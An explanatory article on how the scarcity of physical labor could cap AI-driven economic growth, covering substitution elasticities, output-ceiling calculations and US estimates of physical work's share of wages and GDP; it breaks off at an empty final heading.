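# Physical labor's share of the economy as a limit on AI-driven growth

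## Why physical work might limit growth from AI

Physical work, such as laying bricks, lifting patients, stocking shelves, or repairing pipes, needs a body or a machine to act on the world. AI has taken over computer tasks much faster than robots have taken over physical ones. Economists and AI researchers therefore ask how far AI can raise output while the physical part of production still depends on people. Some expect AI to make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, and others expect a modest speed-up.

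A building firm might have ten people in the office and twenty on site, all on the same pay, and finish twenty houses a year. If an AI system did the drawings, permits, scheduling and accounts for free, the firm's wage bill would fall by a third and its houses would get cheaper, but the twenty site workers would still finish twenty houses a year. If the ten office workers retrained as bricklayers, the firm could finish thirty. To build more, it would need recruits from elsewhere, machines that lay bricks, or designs that take fewer hours on site. The world economy as a whole has only the last two options, because there are no workers outside it to recruit.

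The wage bill is the total that an economy pays its workers, and the labor share is the fraction of GDP that goes to them. Physical work's share can be measured in hours, jobs, wages or GDP, and the figure depends on which is used. Physical work accounts for two-thirds of the building firm's wage bill but a smaller fraction of the income the firm generates, because some of that income goes to the owners of equipment and land.

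How much the scarce part matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ between design and site work is 0.5 and design gets 10% cheaper, builders use about 5% more design for each hour on site, so design's share of their spending falls. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the one that gets cheaper shrinks as a share of costs. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the cheaper input's share grows. The building firm uses office and site work in a fixed ratio, so its σ is zero.

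### Farming, cotton and the Baumol effect

Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending and to hold back growth overall. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming is the usual example. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that hundreds of years ago, farming made up so much of the economy that GDP grew about as fast as farm productivity. Then machines took over much of the work, food became plentiful, and people in rich countries spent their extra income on other things. Farming is now such a small part of GDP that improving its productivity barely raises the total.

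Cotton's share of the economy, unlike farming's, rose for a time when British mills mechanized spinning and weaving during the Industrial Revolution. Cloth became far cheaper, and people who had owned few clothes bought enough more of it to outweigh the fall in price. Davidson argues that farming's share would likewise have fallen less if people had kept wanting more food.

How much physical work limits growth therefore depends heavily on whether cheap cognitive work resembles food or cloth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, even Besiroglu, the more bullish of the two, makes the farming comparison. If AI struggles with tasks that need a body, manufactured goods and buildings stay expensive while the price of knowledge work falls.

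Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put the effect into a growth model. Output comes from a large number of tasks with σ below 1, which they call a "weak link" production function because the worst-performed tasks limit the total. Capital does a fraction β of the tasks and labor does the rest. With K for capital, L for labor and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the split of income between them is

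capital's share ÷ labor's share = (β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but since ρ is negative, adding more machines per worker lowers it by making the machines' output cheap. With σ at 0.5, raising β from one-half to two-thirds quadruples the ratio of capital's share to labor's, and a fourfold rise in machines per worker cancels that increase. In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until people have almost none left. Growth stays steady, and workers still collect about two-thirds of GDP because their few tasks are essential and expensive.

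The tasks that stay with people need not be hard to automate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas, who earn $17.47 an hour in Washington, DC, although machines can already pour coffee. Customers there are rich enough to pay for a person to serve them. Some physical work may likewise keep its share of spending long after robots could do it.

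### Workers that an economy can manufacture

Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at 3% growth.

The argument starts from the fact that a growing economy can spend part of its output on more machines but not on more adults. In Davidson's account, this was different before about 1880, when more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Growth rose from about 0.03% a year to 0.3% over thousands of years, then to 3% over a few hundred. Richer families then began to have fewer children, which ended this feedback loop, and growth per person in the leading economies settled near 2% a year.

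Suppose a company sells robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. Firms could then use their profits to buy more robots, so higher output would again lead to a larger workforce, which would raise output further. Doubling the number of workers and machines would double output even without new ideas, because firms could build a second copy of each factory from the same design. If the larger workforce also produced better designs, output would more than double, and each round of growth would be faster than the last.

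In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy without technical progress and find that growth still passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of income that the economy saves. Using chip prices at the time and an estimate of the brain's computing rate, they put the cost at about $15,000, which meets this condition at a saving rate of 20%. They acknowledge that the result would not hold at those prices if the brain's computing rate were higher than they estimate, but they expect computing to get cheaper.

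That $15,000 covers only a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave robots out, and mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000, a price that could fall as production grows. If every AI worker needed such a robot at that price, the saving rate required by their formula would be above 80%, twice the East Asian rate they cite as a precedent.

Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself until its productivity at cognitive tasks has no limit. If σ is 1 or above, output explodes too. But they regard it as uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential to production, and in that case the direct effect on output may be modest. They note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated when they wrote. A very capable AI might still raise output indirectly by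 inventing much better ways of doing physical work, but they note that this requires a separate assumption that it can do so without running into natural limits.

How much physical work limits growth also depends on which physical input is scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which machines perform all productive physical actions and need only instructions, from a person or from AI. The scarce physical input in that economy is machines, and it can build more of them, which it couldn't do if the scarce input were human labor.

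### When some tasks stay with people

Davidson gives the example of making cheese sandwiches. If machines make the bread and cheese very quickly but a person still has to put each sandwich together, that person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made. Davidson offers this as a plausible explanation of why extensive automation since 1900 has not made growth accelerate, and concedes that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold growth back even after very impressive progress in AI.

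Davidson has several replies. Firms might reorganize work so that they no longer need the tasks that are hard to automate. Growth can also keep accelerating without full automation, provided machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, such as half, then two-thirds, then three-quarters. Even if some tasks can never be automated, growth can spike before those tasks limit it. If human care were the last bottleneck, for example, the rest of the economy could grow very quickly while care was a small part of GDP, and the spike would end only when care dominated spending. This argument is weaker for physical work as a whole, which starts from a much larger share of GDP and so leaves less room for a spike.

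Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of this kind of spike. In their model, all tasks matter equally, AI supplies unlimited input to most of them, and the people it displaces move evenly into the rest. If 10% of tasks stay with people and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Without retraining, which puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, output would rise only tenfold. On less favorable assumptions, with 25% of tasks left and σ at one-third, they get an eightfold rise.

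Whether such a jump counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise averages at least 30% a year if it happens within about seventeen years, but an eightfold rise reaches that rate only if it happens within about eight. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that AI input will not be unlimited, that the change could be slow, and that they have no good information on the fraction of tasks that would remain unautomated. That missing information is a serious problem for physical work, because if half of all tasks remained instead of a tenth, with σ still at 0.5, the 100-fold gain would shrink to fourfold.

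They treat slow progress in robotics as a separate objection and call it one of the more compelling ones, because if output rose 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, growth would never reach 30% a year. They still judge it unlikely to block explosive growth. Based on earlier studies, they put the largest plausible gap between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation at a factor of ten billion in training computation. Rising investment and better chips and software would close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They also point out that when tasks are complements, automating the last ones releases the most growth. But their estimate covers only computation, and a workforce of robots also needs factories, motors and materials.

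They also consider other physical inputs. Based on past accelerations in growth, they estimate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold before reaching their limits. They again call such a bottleneck "unlikely".

Clancy reads the same history less favorably. Machines have been replacing dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators for a century, but those workers moved to other jobs and growth stayed at about 2%. The first obstacle to faster growth that Clancy lists is that "most tasks today require the ability to do stuff in the physical world". Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. If 75% of tasks were automated, having ten times as many digital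 workers would, by a conservative estimate, raise output as much as doubling all human labor.

Estimates of the odds of explosive growth reflect these differences. Davidson put them at about 30% by 2100, though he said he might have given 15% or 60% on another day. His estimate rises to about 60% if AI robots are developed this century, after allowing roughly 25% for an unforeseen bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not once AI can do most or all tasks, and think anything under 20% is unreasonably low. They cite Davidson's 30% as though it already assumed advanced AI. In the debate, Besiroglu gave 65% and Clancy gave 10% to 20%. All of these estimates except Davidson's overall 30% assume AI that can do nearly everything people do, so they are of little help in judging growth in a world with abundant AI thinkers and few robots. They are best read as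 early positions in a debate that later work has developed.

### What decides how tight the limit is

How much physical work limits growth from AI depends on its share of the economy, how easily physical and cognitive work can substitute for each other, and how quickly physical work can expand.

One can try to measure physical labor's share of the economy from surveys of what people do in their jobs and what they earn. It was the number Erdil and Besiroglu had the least evidence for.

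The elasticity of substitution is harder to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu borrow a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on capital and labor in the US economy, but site work and design may not replace each other as readily as machines and workers do in general. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes the paper, acknowledges that leaving 25% of tasks unautomated could plausibly prevent explosive growth if complementarity is strong.

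More recent models differ on how much weak links limit growth. According to the survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that weak links slow growth even when AI automates both goods and ideas, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation is fast enough. Physical work could be automated long after cognitive work. In an illustrative calculation in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Davidson's 2021 forecast relies on a much shorter gap. Davidson treats a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, as probably enough to bring the necessary robots quickly, but gives no argument for this.

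## How much of wages and output depends on physical work

US estimates of physical work's share range from 20% to 66%. Much of the variation depends on what researchers count as physical and whether they measure tasks, jobs, hours or pay. Manual work accounts for roughly 20% to 30% of US wages, or about 12% to 18% of GDP. If physical work also includes jobs that people have to do in person, such as surgery and classroom teaching, its share of wages rises to about half.

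### From a list of tasks to a share of pay

Several of the estimates start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 18,000 tasks across some 900 occupations. Researchers label each task as physical or not and estimate how much of a worker's time it takes. Multiplying the time spent on physical tasks by the number of people in each occupation gives physical work's share of all hours, and weighting those hours by pay gives its share of total wages. Multiplying its share of wages by the fraction of GDP paid to workers gives its share of GDP.

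Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, carry out every step except the conversion to GDP. They used Google's Gemini model to sort O*NET's tasks into three manual and three cognitive classes. The manual classes are routine work, such as sorting and repetitive assembly; work that needs adjustment on the spot, such as truck driving, cleaning and complex repairs; and personal service, such as caregiving, serving food and cutting hair. The cognitive classes range from data entry to medical diagnosis and negotiation.

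Bouquet and Sheffi estimate how much time workers spend on each task from O*NET's surveys, in which workers report whether they do a task and how often, on a scale from yearly to hourly. They convert each answer into a number of times per year, such as 260 for a daily task and 2,080 for an hourly one. A task's share of the job is its yearly count divided by the total for all the job's tasks. Farm labor contractors, for example, perform their seven listed tasks about 1,960 times a year in all. They supervise workers about 471 times, or 24% of the total, and provide food, water and sanitation about 287 times, or 15%.

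Bouquet and Sheffi then combine these shares with 2024 census data on hours and earnings. The three manual classes account for 28.9% of labor input (hours worked, converted into full-time jobs) but 20.0% of the wage bill. An hour of manual work therefore earns about 62% as much as an hour of cognitive work.

That pay gap comes entirely from differences between occupations, because the method assigns every task in an occupation the same hourly rate. An hour a nurse spends moving a patient counts for the same pay as an hour spent on records. Hospitals may value the two tasks differently, but that difference doesn't appear in pay data.

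The same paper gives some support for treating physical work as the part that AI leaves scarce. Bouquet and Sheffi matched the paper's tasks to 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could help workers do faster. About 94% of manual labor input went to tasks that language models could not meaningfully speed up, compared with 22% of cognitive labor input. The ratings cover only language models, so they don't show what robots could do.

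### Other estimates for the United States

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites a 2023 government survey of job requirements, in which 29.6% of workers needed to use their feet or legs and 34.0% did no keyboarding. The paper also sorts whole occupations into manual and cognitive. The manual group, which includes cleaners, cooks, health aides, security guards, builders, mechanics, factory workers and drivers, accounts for 44% of jobs and 30% of earnings.

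*Agents, robots, and us*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), similarly estimates that activities requiring physical capabilities take up about 35% of US work hours. These activities fill more than half the working day for about 40% of workers.

Researchers have also approached the question by estimating how much work people can do remotely. In an essay on automating remote work, Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether a person could do each O*NET task entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The model labeled 34% of tasks as remote, leaving 66% that are not. Epoch AI compares this with a 2020 study by Dingel and Neiman, who found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home and that those jobs paid 46% of wages. The other 63% of jobs therefore paid 54% of wages.

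| Source | What counts as physical | Share of what | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Tasks in the three manual classes | Wage bill | 20.0% | 2024 data |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Tasks in the three manual classes | Labor input | 28.9% | 2024 data |
| Kording and Marinescu | Needing to use feet or legs | Workers | 29.6% | 2023 data |
| Kording and Marinescu | Manual occupations | Earnings | 30% | 2023 data |
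| Kording and Marinescu | No keyboarding | Workers | 34.0% | 2023 data |
| Yee and colleagues | Activities needing physical capabilities | Work hours | About 35% | Published 2025 |
| Kording and Marinescu | Manual occupations | Jobs | 44% | 2023 data |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can't do entirely from home | Wages | 54% | Published 2020 |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can't do entirely from home | Jobs | 63% | Published 2020 |
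| Epoch AI | Tasks that people can't do remotely | O*NET tasks | 66% | 2024 or later |

### Why the estimates differ

The widest gap is between manual work and in-person work. Most classifications of manual work leave out surgeons and teachers, whose jobs depend heavily on knowledge. But an AI system without a body can't do either job in full, because a surgeon operates by hand and a teacher manages a room of children.

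Kording and Marinescu define physical work broadly enough to include surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching. But for their economic model they use the 29.6% of workers who need their feet or legs, and support it with the figures for keyboarding and for earnings in manual occupations. The earnings figure leaves out surgeons, lawyers and teachers. In their occupational data, adding everyone in education and the skilled health professions to the manual group would raise its share of earnings from roughly 30% to 46%, and its share of jobs from 44% to 56%. This probably overstates the physical work in those two groups, since teachers also plan lessons and doctors also write up notes, but it still leaves out cashiers, whom the classification puts with office workers even though they have to be in the shop.

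How much work has to happen in person also depends on how much quality people will give up. Dingel and Neiman asked which jobs could continue at home during a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call in place of a visit to the doctor. Epoch AI asked which tasks an AI agent with a computer might take over, and suggests that this difference in purpose explains part of the gap between the two results. Kording and Marinescu cite a figure of 60% of workers who could telework at the height of the pandemic. That would leave only 40% of workers who had to be there in person, compared with Dingel and Neiman's 63% of jobs.

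Labeling whole jobs also gives different results from labeling tasks. Plumbers write invoices and construction managers walk around building sites, but labeling the whole job counts the invoices as physical work and the site visits as cognitive work. This helps explain why manual occupations hold 44% of jobs while manual tasks take up only 28.9% of labor input. Because jobs can mix remote and in-person tasks, fully remote occupations are also less common than remote tasks. In Epoch AI's data, 34% of tasks are remote, but only 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks remote. Counting only the three most important tasks raises that share to 18%.

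Epoch AI's 66% is the hardest of these figures to compare because it is a share of tasks, not of time or money. A task that takes an hour a year can count as much as one that fills every day, and an occupation with a long task list can count for more than one that employs more people but has a shorter list. Epoch AI nevertheless treats the remaining 34% as the remote share of work when it estimates how much automation would raise GDP.

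Weighting by pay lowers the physical share in every study that reports figures with and without this weighting: from 28.9% to 20.0% in Bouquet and Sheffi, from 44% to 30% in Kording and Marinescu, and from 63% to 54% in Dingel and Neiman. In competitive markets, firms pay workers roughly what an extra hour of their work adds to output, so the pay-weighted share is the better guide to how small changes in physical work affect output. It is a poor guide to large changes because other work depends on physical work. If all manual workers stayed home, output would fall by far more than 20%, since shops would soon have nothing to sell.

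These figures help fill the gap Erdil and Besiroglu left. Their 100-fold example leaves 10% of tasks to people. Physical work's share of pay is at least twice that on every measure in the table, and more than five times that on the in-person definition.

### Weak points in the measurements

O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks in a job take the same amount of time to do once. This understates the time spent on long but rare tasks, such as replacing a roof, and overstates the time spent on quick tasks that workers repeat all day.

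The assumption could greatly affect the physical share. If manual tasks took twice as long as the cognitive tasks in the same job, the manual share of labor input could be as high as 45%. If they took half as long, it could be as low as 17%. The true figure depends on how much manual and cognitive tasks mix within jobs, because the assumption makes no difference for a job that is entirely manual.

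Bouquet and Sheffi test their method by assuming that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares account for 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% when they take five times as long. Both groups include manual and cognitive tasks, so the test doesn't show how much the total manual share would change. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest checking the task durations against time-use surveys.

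Turning survey answers into yearly counts also involves judgment. When Bouquet and Sheffi counted an hourly task 100 times as much as a yearly one, instead of 2,080 times, the task shares barely changed. The shares changed more with a scale based on a 365-day working year.

Their sample also leaves out many workers. O*NET lacks usable survey answers for some occupations, and others drop out when the researchers match O*NET's job categories to the census. The remaining occupations cover 65.3% of labor input and 60.8% of pay. The manual share of the whole wage bill would be about 12% if none of the missing pay went to manual work and about 51% if all of it did. Both extremes are implausible. The missing workers earn about a fifth more per hour than those in the sample, so their work may be less manual, and the 20.0% estimate may be slightly too high.

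The census data behind these figures exclude the self-employed, and so miss many independent builders, plumbers and hairdressers. Including them could push the estimate back up.

Language models do much of the labeling, and researchers have only partly checked it. Bouquet and Sheffi compared Gemini's results with older occupational scores that economists built without a language model. The correlation was 0.67 for routine manual work and 0.76 for non-routine manual work, but only 0.31 for personal service. Care and hospitality jobs are therefore the least certain part of the manual total, though they make up only 5.4% of labor input. Epoch AI's author read a small random sample of GPT-4o's labels and thought they seemed accurate.

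The choice of categories limits the results even if a model applies them consistently. Gemini had to put each task in one class, so a task such as directing farm workers and driving them to the fields had to count as wholly manual or wholly cognitive. Other studies have no separate category for physical work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses a single label for tasks that need heavy physical manipulation, complex social skills or creativity. That label may help predict which tasks will be difficult for AI, but a total for it would include songwriting as well as bricklaying.

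Measures based on whole occupations avoid some of these problems. Kording and Marinescu's 30% of earnings doesn't depend on a language model's labels or on guesses about how long tasks take, and it covers far more of the workforce. But it divides jobs crudely into manual and cognitive. Bouquet and Sheffi's 20% has different sources of error, so the two figures make a reasonable range for manual work, though not for all work done in person.

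### From wages to GDP

Converting these shares of wages into shares of GDP requires a figure for the US labor share, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, put at 58.4% in 2019, down from 67.8% in 1987. With a round figure of 60%, the calculation is

20% of wages × 60% = 12% of GDP

30% of wages × 60% = 18% of GDP

More recent figures for the labor share are lower. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that 52.8% is the smallest share on record. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, describes that number as a share of GDP and notes that it was 63.9% in early 2000. But Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, plots it as a share of nonfarm business income, which leaves out farms and government. Government output consists largely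 of the work of public employees, so labor's share of the whole economy is probably higher than 52.8%. If 52.8% did apply to all of GDP, manual workers' pay would be about 11% to 16% of GDP, while jobs that must be done in person would account for about 32% on Dingel and Neiman's figures. The choice of labor share therefore matters less than the definition of physical work.

This calculation requires the share of pay that goes to physical work, rather than its share of jobs. Multiplying the 44% of jobs in manual occupations by a labor share of 60% gives 26% of GDP, which is too high because those jobs pay less than average. Using the share of pay still leaves a small mismatch, because the labor share includes benefits such as health insurance, while the studies of physical work measure only wages and salaries. If manual workers receive fewer benefits relative to their pay, the 12% to 18%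 estimate slightly overstates their share of GDP.

The 12% to 18% also leaves out every physical input except people. A bricklayer needs bricks, scaffolding, fuel and land. Part of what customers pay for these goes to other workers, such as those who make the bricks, and the rest goes to the owners of factories, equipment, energy sources and land. The owners' income is part of the 40% of GDP that doesn't go to labor, which also includes profits from software and patents, which are not physical.

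Dividing that 40% into physical and non-physical parts is difficult. If half of it came from physical assets, all physical inputs together would account for 32% to 38% of GDP. Kording and Marinescu need a number of this sort for their model, because its physical sector uses machines as well as people. They choose an illustrative value and let readers change it, since economists have long found such numbers hard to estimate. The 12% to 18% is therefore best read as the share of GDP that pays for manual labor, not the share that depends on the physical world.

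### Poorer countries

All these figures describe the United States, while the debate about explosive growth concerns world output. Yee and colleagues expect many of their findings to hold in other advanced economies, but don't say the same of poorer ones. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to other countries, and Epoch AI notes that the results correlated well with how many people there reported working from home during the pandemic.

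Poorer countries have more of their workers in farming and other manual jobs, so physical work probably makes up a larger share of jobs there than in the United States. American data may also understate the difference, because O*NET describes how Americans do a job, and a farmer who plows and harvests by hand does more physical work than one who drives a tractor and keeps accounts on a computer. Many people in poorer countries also work for themselves or their families and receive no wage, so the physical share of wages is less informative there. Rich countries produce a large part of world output, so the American figure is probably closer to the physical share of world GDP than to the physical share of the world's jobs.

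## How far output can rise while physical work stays scarce

If AI made cognitive work unlimited while physical work stayed at today's level, US output could rise to between 1.5 and 11 times what it is now. That range assumes σ between physical and cognitive work is 0.5 or 0.6, and covers narrow and broad definitions of physical work. If σ is 1 or more, output has no upper limit. Nobody seems to have estimated this σ directly, so researchers borrow estimates for other pairs of inputs, and their growth forecasts depend heavily on which estimate they borrow.

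### The output ceiling

The usual model is a constant-elasticity production function, which combines two inputs and assumes that σ stays the same however much of each the economy uses. With C for cognitive input, P for physical input and Y for output,

Y = A × [(1 − s) × C^ρ + s × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

We measure C and P relative to today's levels, so both equal 1 today. Today's output is then A, and s is the share of income that physical inputs now earn.

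When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks toward zero as cognitive input grows. With unlimited cognitive input and P still at 1, only the physical term remains, and output is A × s^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), the highest multiple of today's output that the economy can reach is

output ceiling = s^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/s. If physical inputs earn 30% of income, output can rise to 3.3 times today's level, and most of the gain comes early. Ten times as much cognitive input raises output 2.7-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it just under 3.3-fold. At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1, so output cannot rise at all, as with the building firm that still finishes twenty houses a year however cheap its drawings become.

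The same logic applies to an economy with many tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that when σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of every task but one is infinite.

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and C^ρ grows without limit, so output does too. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes C^(1 − s) × P^s, which also has no ceiling but can rise slowly. In that case, a 13.8-fold rise in output would take about 42 times as much cognitive input if s is 0.30, and about 2,200 times as much if s is 0.66.

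| Income share of scarce inputs (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 5 | 11.2 | About 2 million |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.1 | About 51,000 |
| 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | About 260 |
| 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | About 42 |

The first two rows use manual work's share of US wages, and the third uses the share of wages paid in jobs that people can't do entirely from home. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the share of O*NET tasks that people can't do remotely. The ceilings in that row are probably too low because it uses a share of tasks rather than pay.

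Ten years of growth at 30% a year would multiply output by 13.8, which is more than any ceiling in the table at σ = 0.6 or below. For the ceiling to allow that much growth, σ would have to be at least 0.62 if s is 0.20, 0.69 if s is 0.30, and 0.86 if s is 0.66. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is too high to matter much. With s at 0.20, a thousand times as much cognitive input would raise output about 150-fold, still far below the ceiling. So complementarity between physical and cognitive work doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth.

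Output can also grow quickly before it reaches a ceiling. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 and still get US growth of 15.4% a year by 2030 in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP is then only 32% higher than it would have been without AI, so the economy still has room to grow.

### Infinite software

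The economist Chad Jones (2026) estimates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an infinite amount of software would make people about 2% richer. Software is about 2% of US GDP. The ceiling formula gives the same result at σ = 0.5, because everything except software earns 98% of income and 1/0.98 is about 1.02.

How far output can rise depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives σ in Jones's model as 0.2 and attributes most of the model's slow growth to that value. At 0.2, infinite software would raise output by only about 0.5%, or by about 2.5% if the people and machines that now produce software moved to other work.

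Jones's example covers only the tasks that software performs today. If AI also took over accounting, law and design, the tasks that remained scarce would make up much less than 98% of the economy.

### When machines are scarce too

Using a share of wages for s assumes that machines, buildings and other capital grow in step with output. That assumption is reasonable over several decades but doubtful over a few years, because building factories takes physical work.

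If the capital stock stayed fixed, capital income would also count as income from scarce inputs. Adding capital's 40% of GDP to manual labor's 12% to 18% makes s 52% to 58%. The ceiling is then 1.7 to 1.9 at σ = 0.5, and 2.3 to 2.7 at σ = 0.6. If only half of that capital is physical, s is 32% to 38% and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 2.6 to 3.1.

If machines instead become as abundant as AI and only manual labor stays scarce, s is just 12% to 18%, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is between 5.6 and 8.3. The ceiling can therefore depend as much on whether machines stay scarce as on how researchers define physical work.

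Korinek and colleagues show how slow investment holds back growth well before the economy reaches any ceiling. In their extreme scenario, GDP rises by 43% if investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, but by 21% if a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by only 1%.

### Epoch AI's two scenarios

Matthew Barnett used the same production function in an early 2025 Epoch AI essay on automating remote work. Barnett set the remote share at 34% and assumed that AI would multiply remote labor by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced workers would move to jobs that people can't do remotely. US GDP about doubles at σ = 0.5, which Barnett considers a pessimistic lower bound, and rises more than tenfold at σ = 10. Spread over a decade, those gains would mean growth of about 7% and 25% a year.

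The graphs behind these figures originally had an error in their starting values. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply from March 2025, gives corrected results. When remote labor rises a thousandfold, output rises 1.5- to 3-fold at σ = 0.5, depending on how many workers move, and 300-fold at σ = 10. The formula reproduces the 1.5 and the 300 when s is 0.66.

The figure of 3 is harder to justify. The function gives that result if remote and non-remote labor both start at 1 and all the remote labor moves into non-remote work, doubling the non-remote total. But if 34% of workers are remote, moving all of them raises the number of non-remote workers by only about half, and output reaches 2.3 times its starting level. If half of them move, as Barnett assumes, output reaches 1.9 times its starting level. The pessimistic scenario therefore agrees with the table once the extra workers are counted.

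In the optimistic scenario, an economy without robots would become 300 times richer with at most about 50% more people building houses, cooking meals and nursing patients. Nearly all the extra output would be things a computer can deliver, and people would have to value them almost as highly as everything else they buy.

### The evidence from working from home

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many economists had predicted a larger drop, and Barnett thinks the millions of people who left the labor force might explain most of the decline. If so, the switch to remote work reduced output very little, which suggests that remote and in-person work can easily replace each other. Fitting the production function to US data since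 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

An accountant who moves from an office to a spare bedroom still does accounting, so no remote task has replaced a physical one. But the data show less in-person work, more remote work and almost the same output, which can look like easy substitution. Estimating the relevant σ requires evidence on whether more remote tasks can make up for lost physical ones, such as whether a restaurant that lost its cooks could make up for them with more bookkeeping.

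Epoch AI's essay considers a version of this objection, that output may have held up because many office tasks had been suitable for remote work all along. Barnett replies that AI could then take over a larger share of the economy, so the gains would be very large either way.

The reply works for a doubling of GDP but not for a tenfold rise. If remote work earns 60% of income, matching the proportion of workers who could telework at the height of the pandemic, then s is 0.40 and output can rise to at most 2.5 times its initial level at σ = 0.5, or about 4 times at σ = 0.6. A tenfold ceiling at σ = 0.5 would require remote work to earn 90% of income. A larger remote share raises the ceiling, but output remains limited unless σ is at least 1.

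The fitted σ is probably too high for other reasons as well. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to remote work, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that didn't move. Government spending also supported output during 2020. Barnett adds that GDP may not have captured a decline in the quality of services.

### A high σ may not last

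Even a correct estimate of σ from recent data might not hold after a thousandfold increase in AI labor. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an economy of accounting firms and bricklaying firms, which both use remote and non-remote work. Customers switch easily between the products of the two types of firm, but neither type can easily substitute one kind of work for the other.

As remote work gets cheaper, accounting gets cheaper relative to bricklaying, and customers buy more of it. At first the whole economy behaves as if σ were about 10. But accounting firms also need some non-remote work, and as they expand, that work takes up a growing share of their costs. Eventually most workers have moved into accounting, cheaper AI no longer lowers prices much, and σ for the whole economy falls below 1.

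How soon that happens depends on how much non-remote work accounting needs. If non-remote work makes up 1% of an accounting firm's inputs and firms can hardly replace it, output rises about 50-fold. If it makes up 25%, output stops at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though σ begins just above 10. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows why estimates from small changes are a poor guide to very large ones.

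### Other stand-ins for σ

Barnett also uses estimates for skilled and unskilled workers, because remote work is more mental than physical. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most fell between 1 and 3. It also found signs that journals favored low estimates, which suggested that the true value was closer to 4.

These studies usually define skill by education, which only roughly matches whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons, nurses and teachers have degrees but work in person, while many call-center workers have no degree and could work from anywhere. A more basic problem is that graduates can also do physical work. If an economy has too many of them, some can wait tables or drive vans. That flexibility is part of what the studies measure, but an AI system without a robot doesn't have it.

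Barnett's lower bound of 0.5 comes from studies of how people divide their spending between food and other goods. This seemed a suitably pessimistic comparison because other goods are poor substitutes for food. But according to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, the underlying paper is about inflation policy in developing countries, and its range of 0.34 to 0.6 is closer to an informed guess than an estimate. Studies of how industries replace one purchased input with another often find values near zero. At the table's σ of 0.2, output would rise by at most 50%, even under the narrowest definition of physical work.

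### Kording and Marinescu's model

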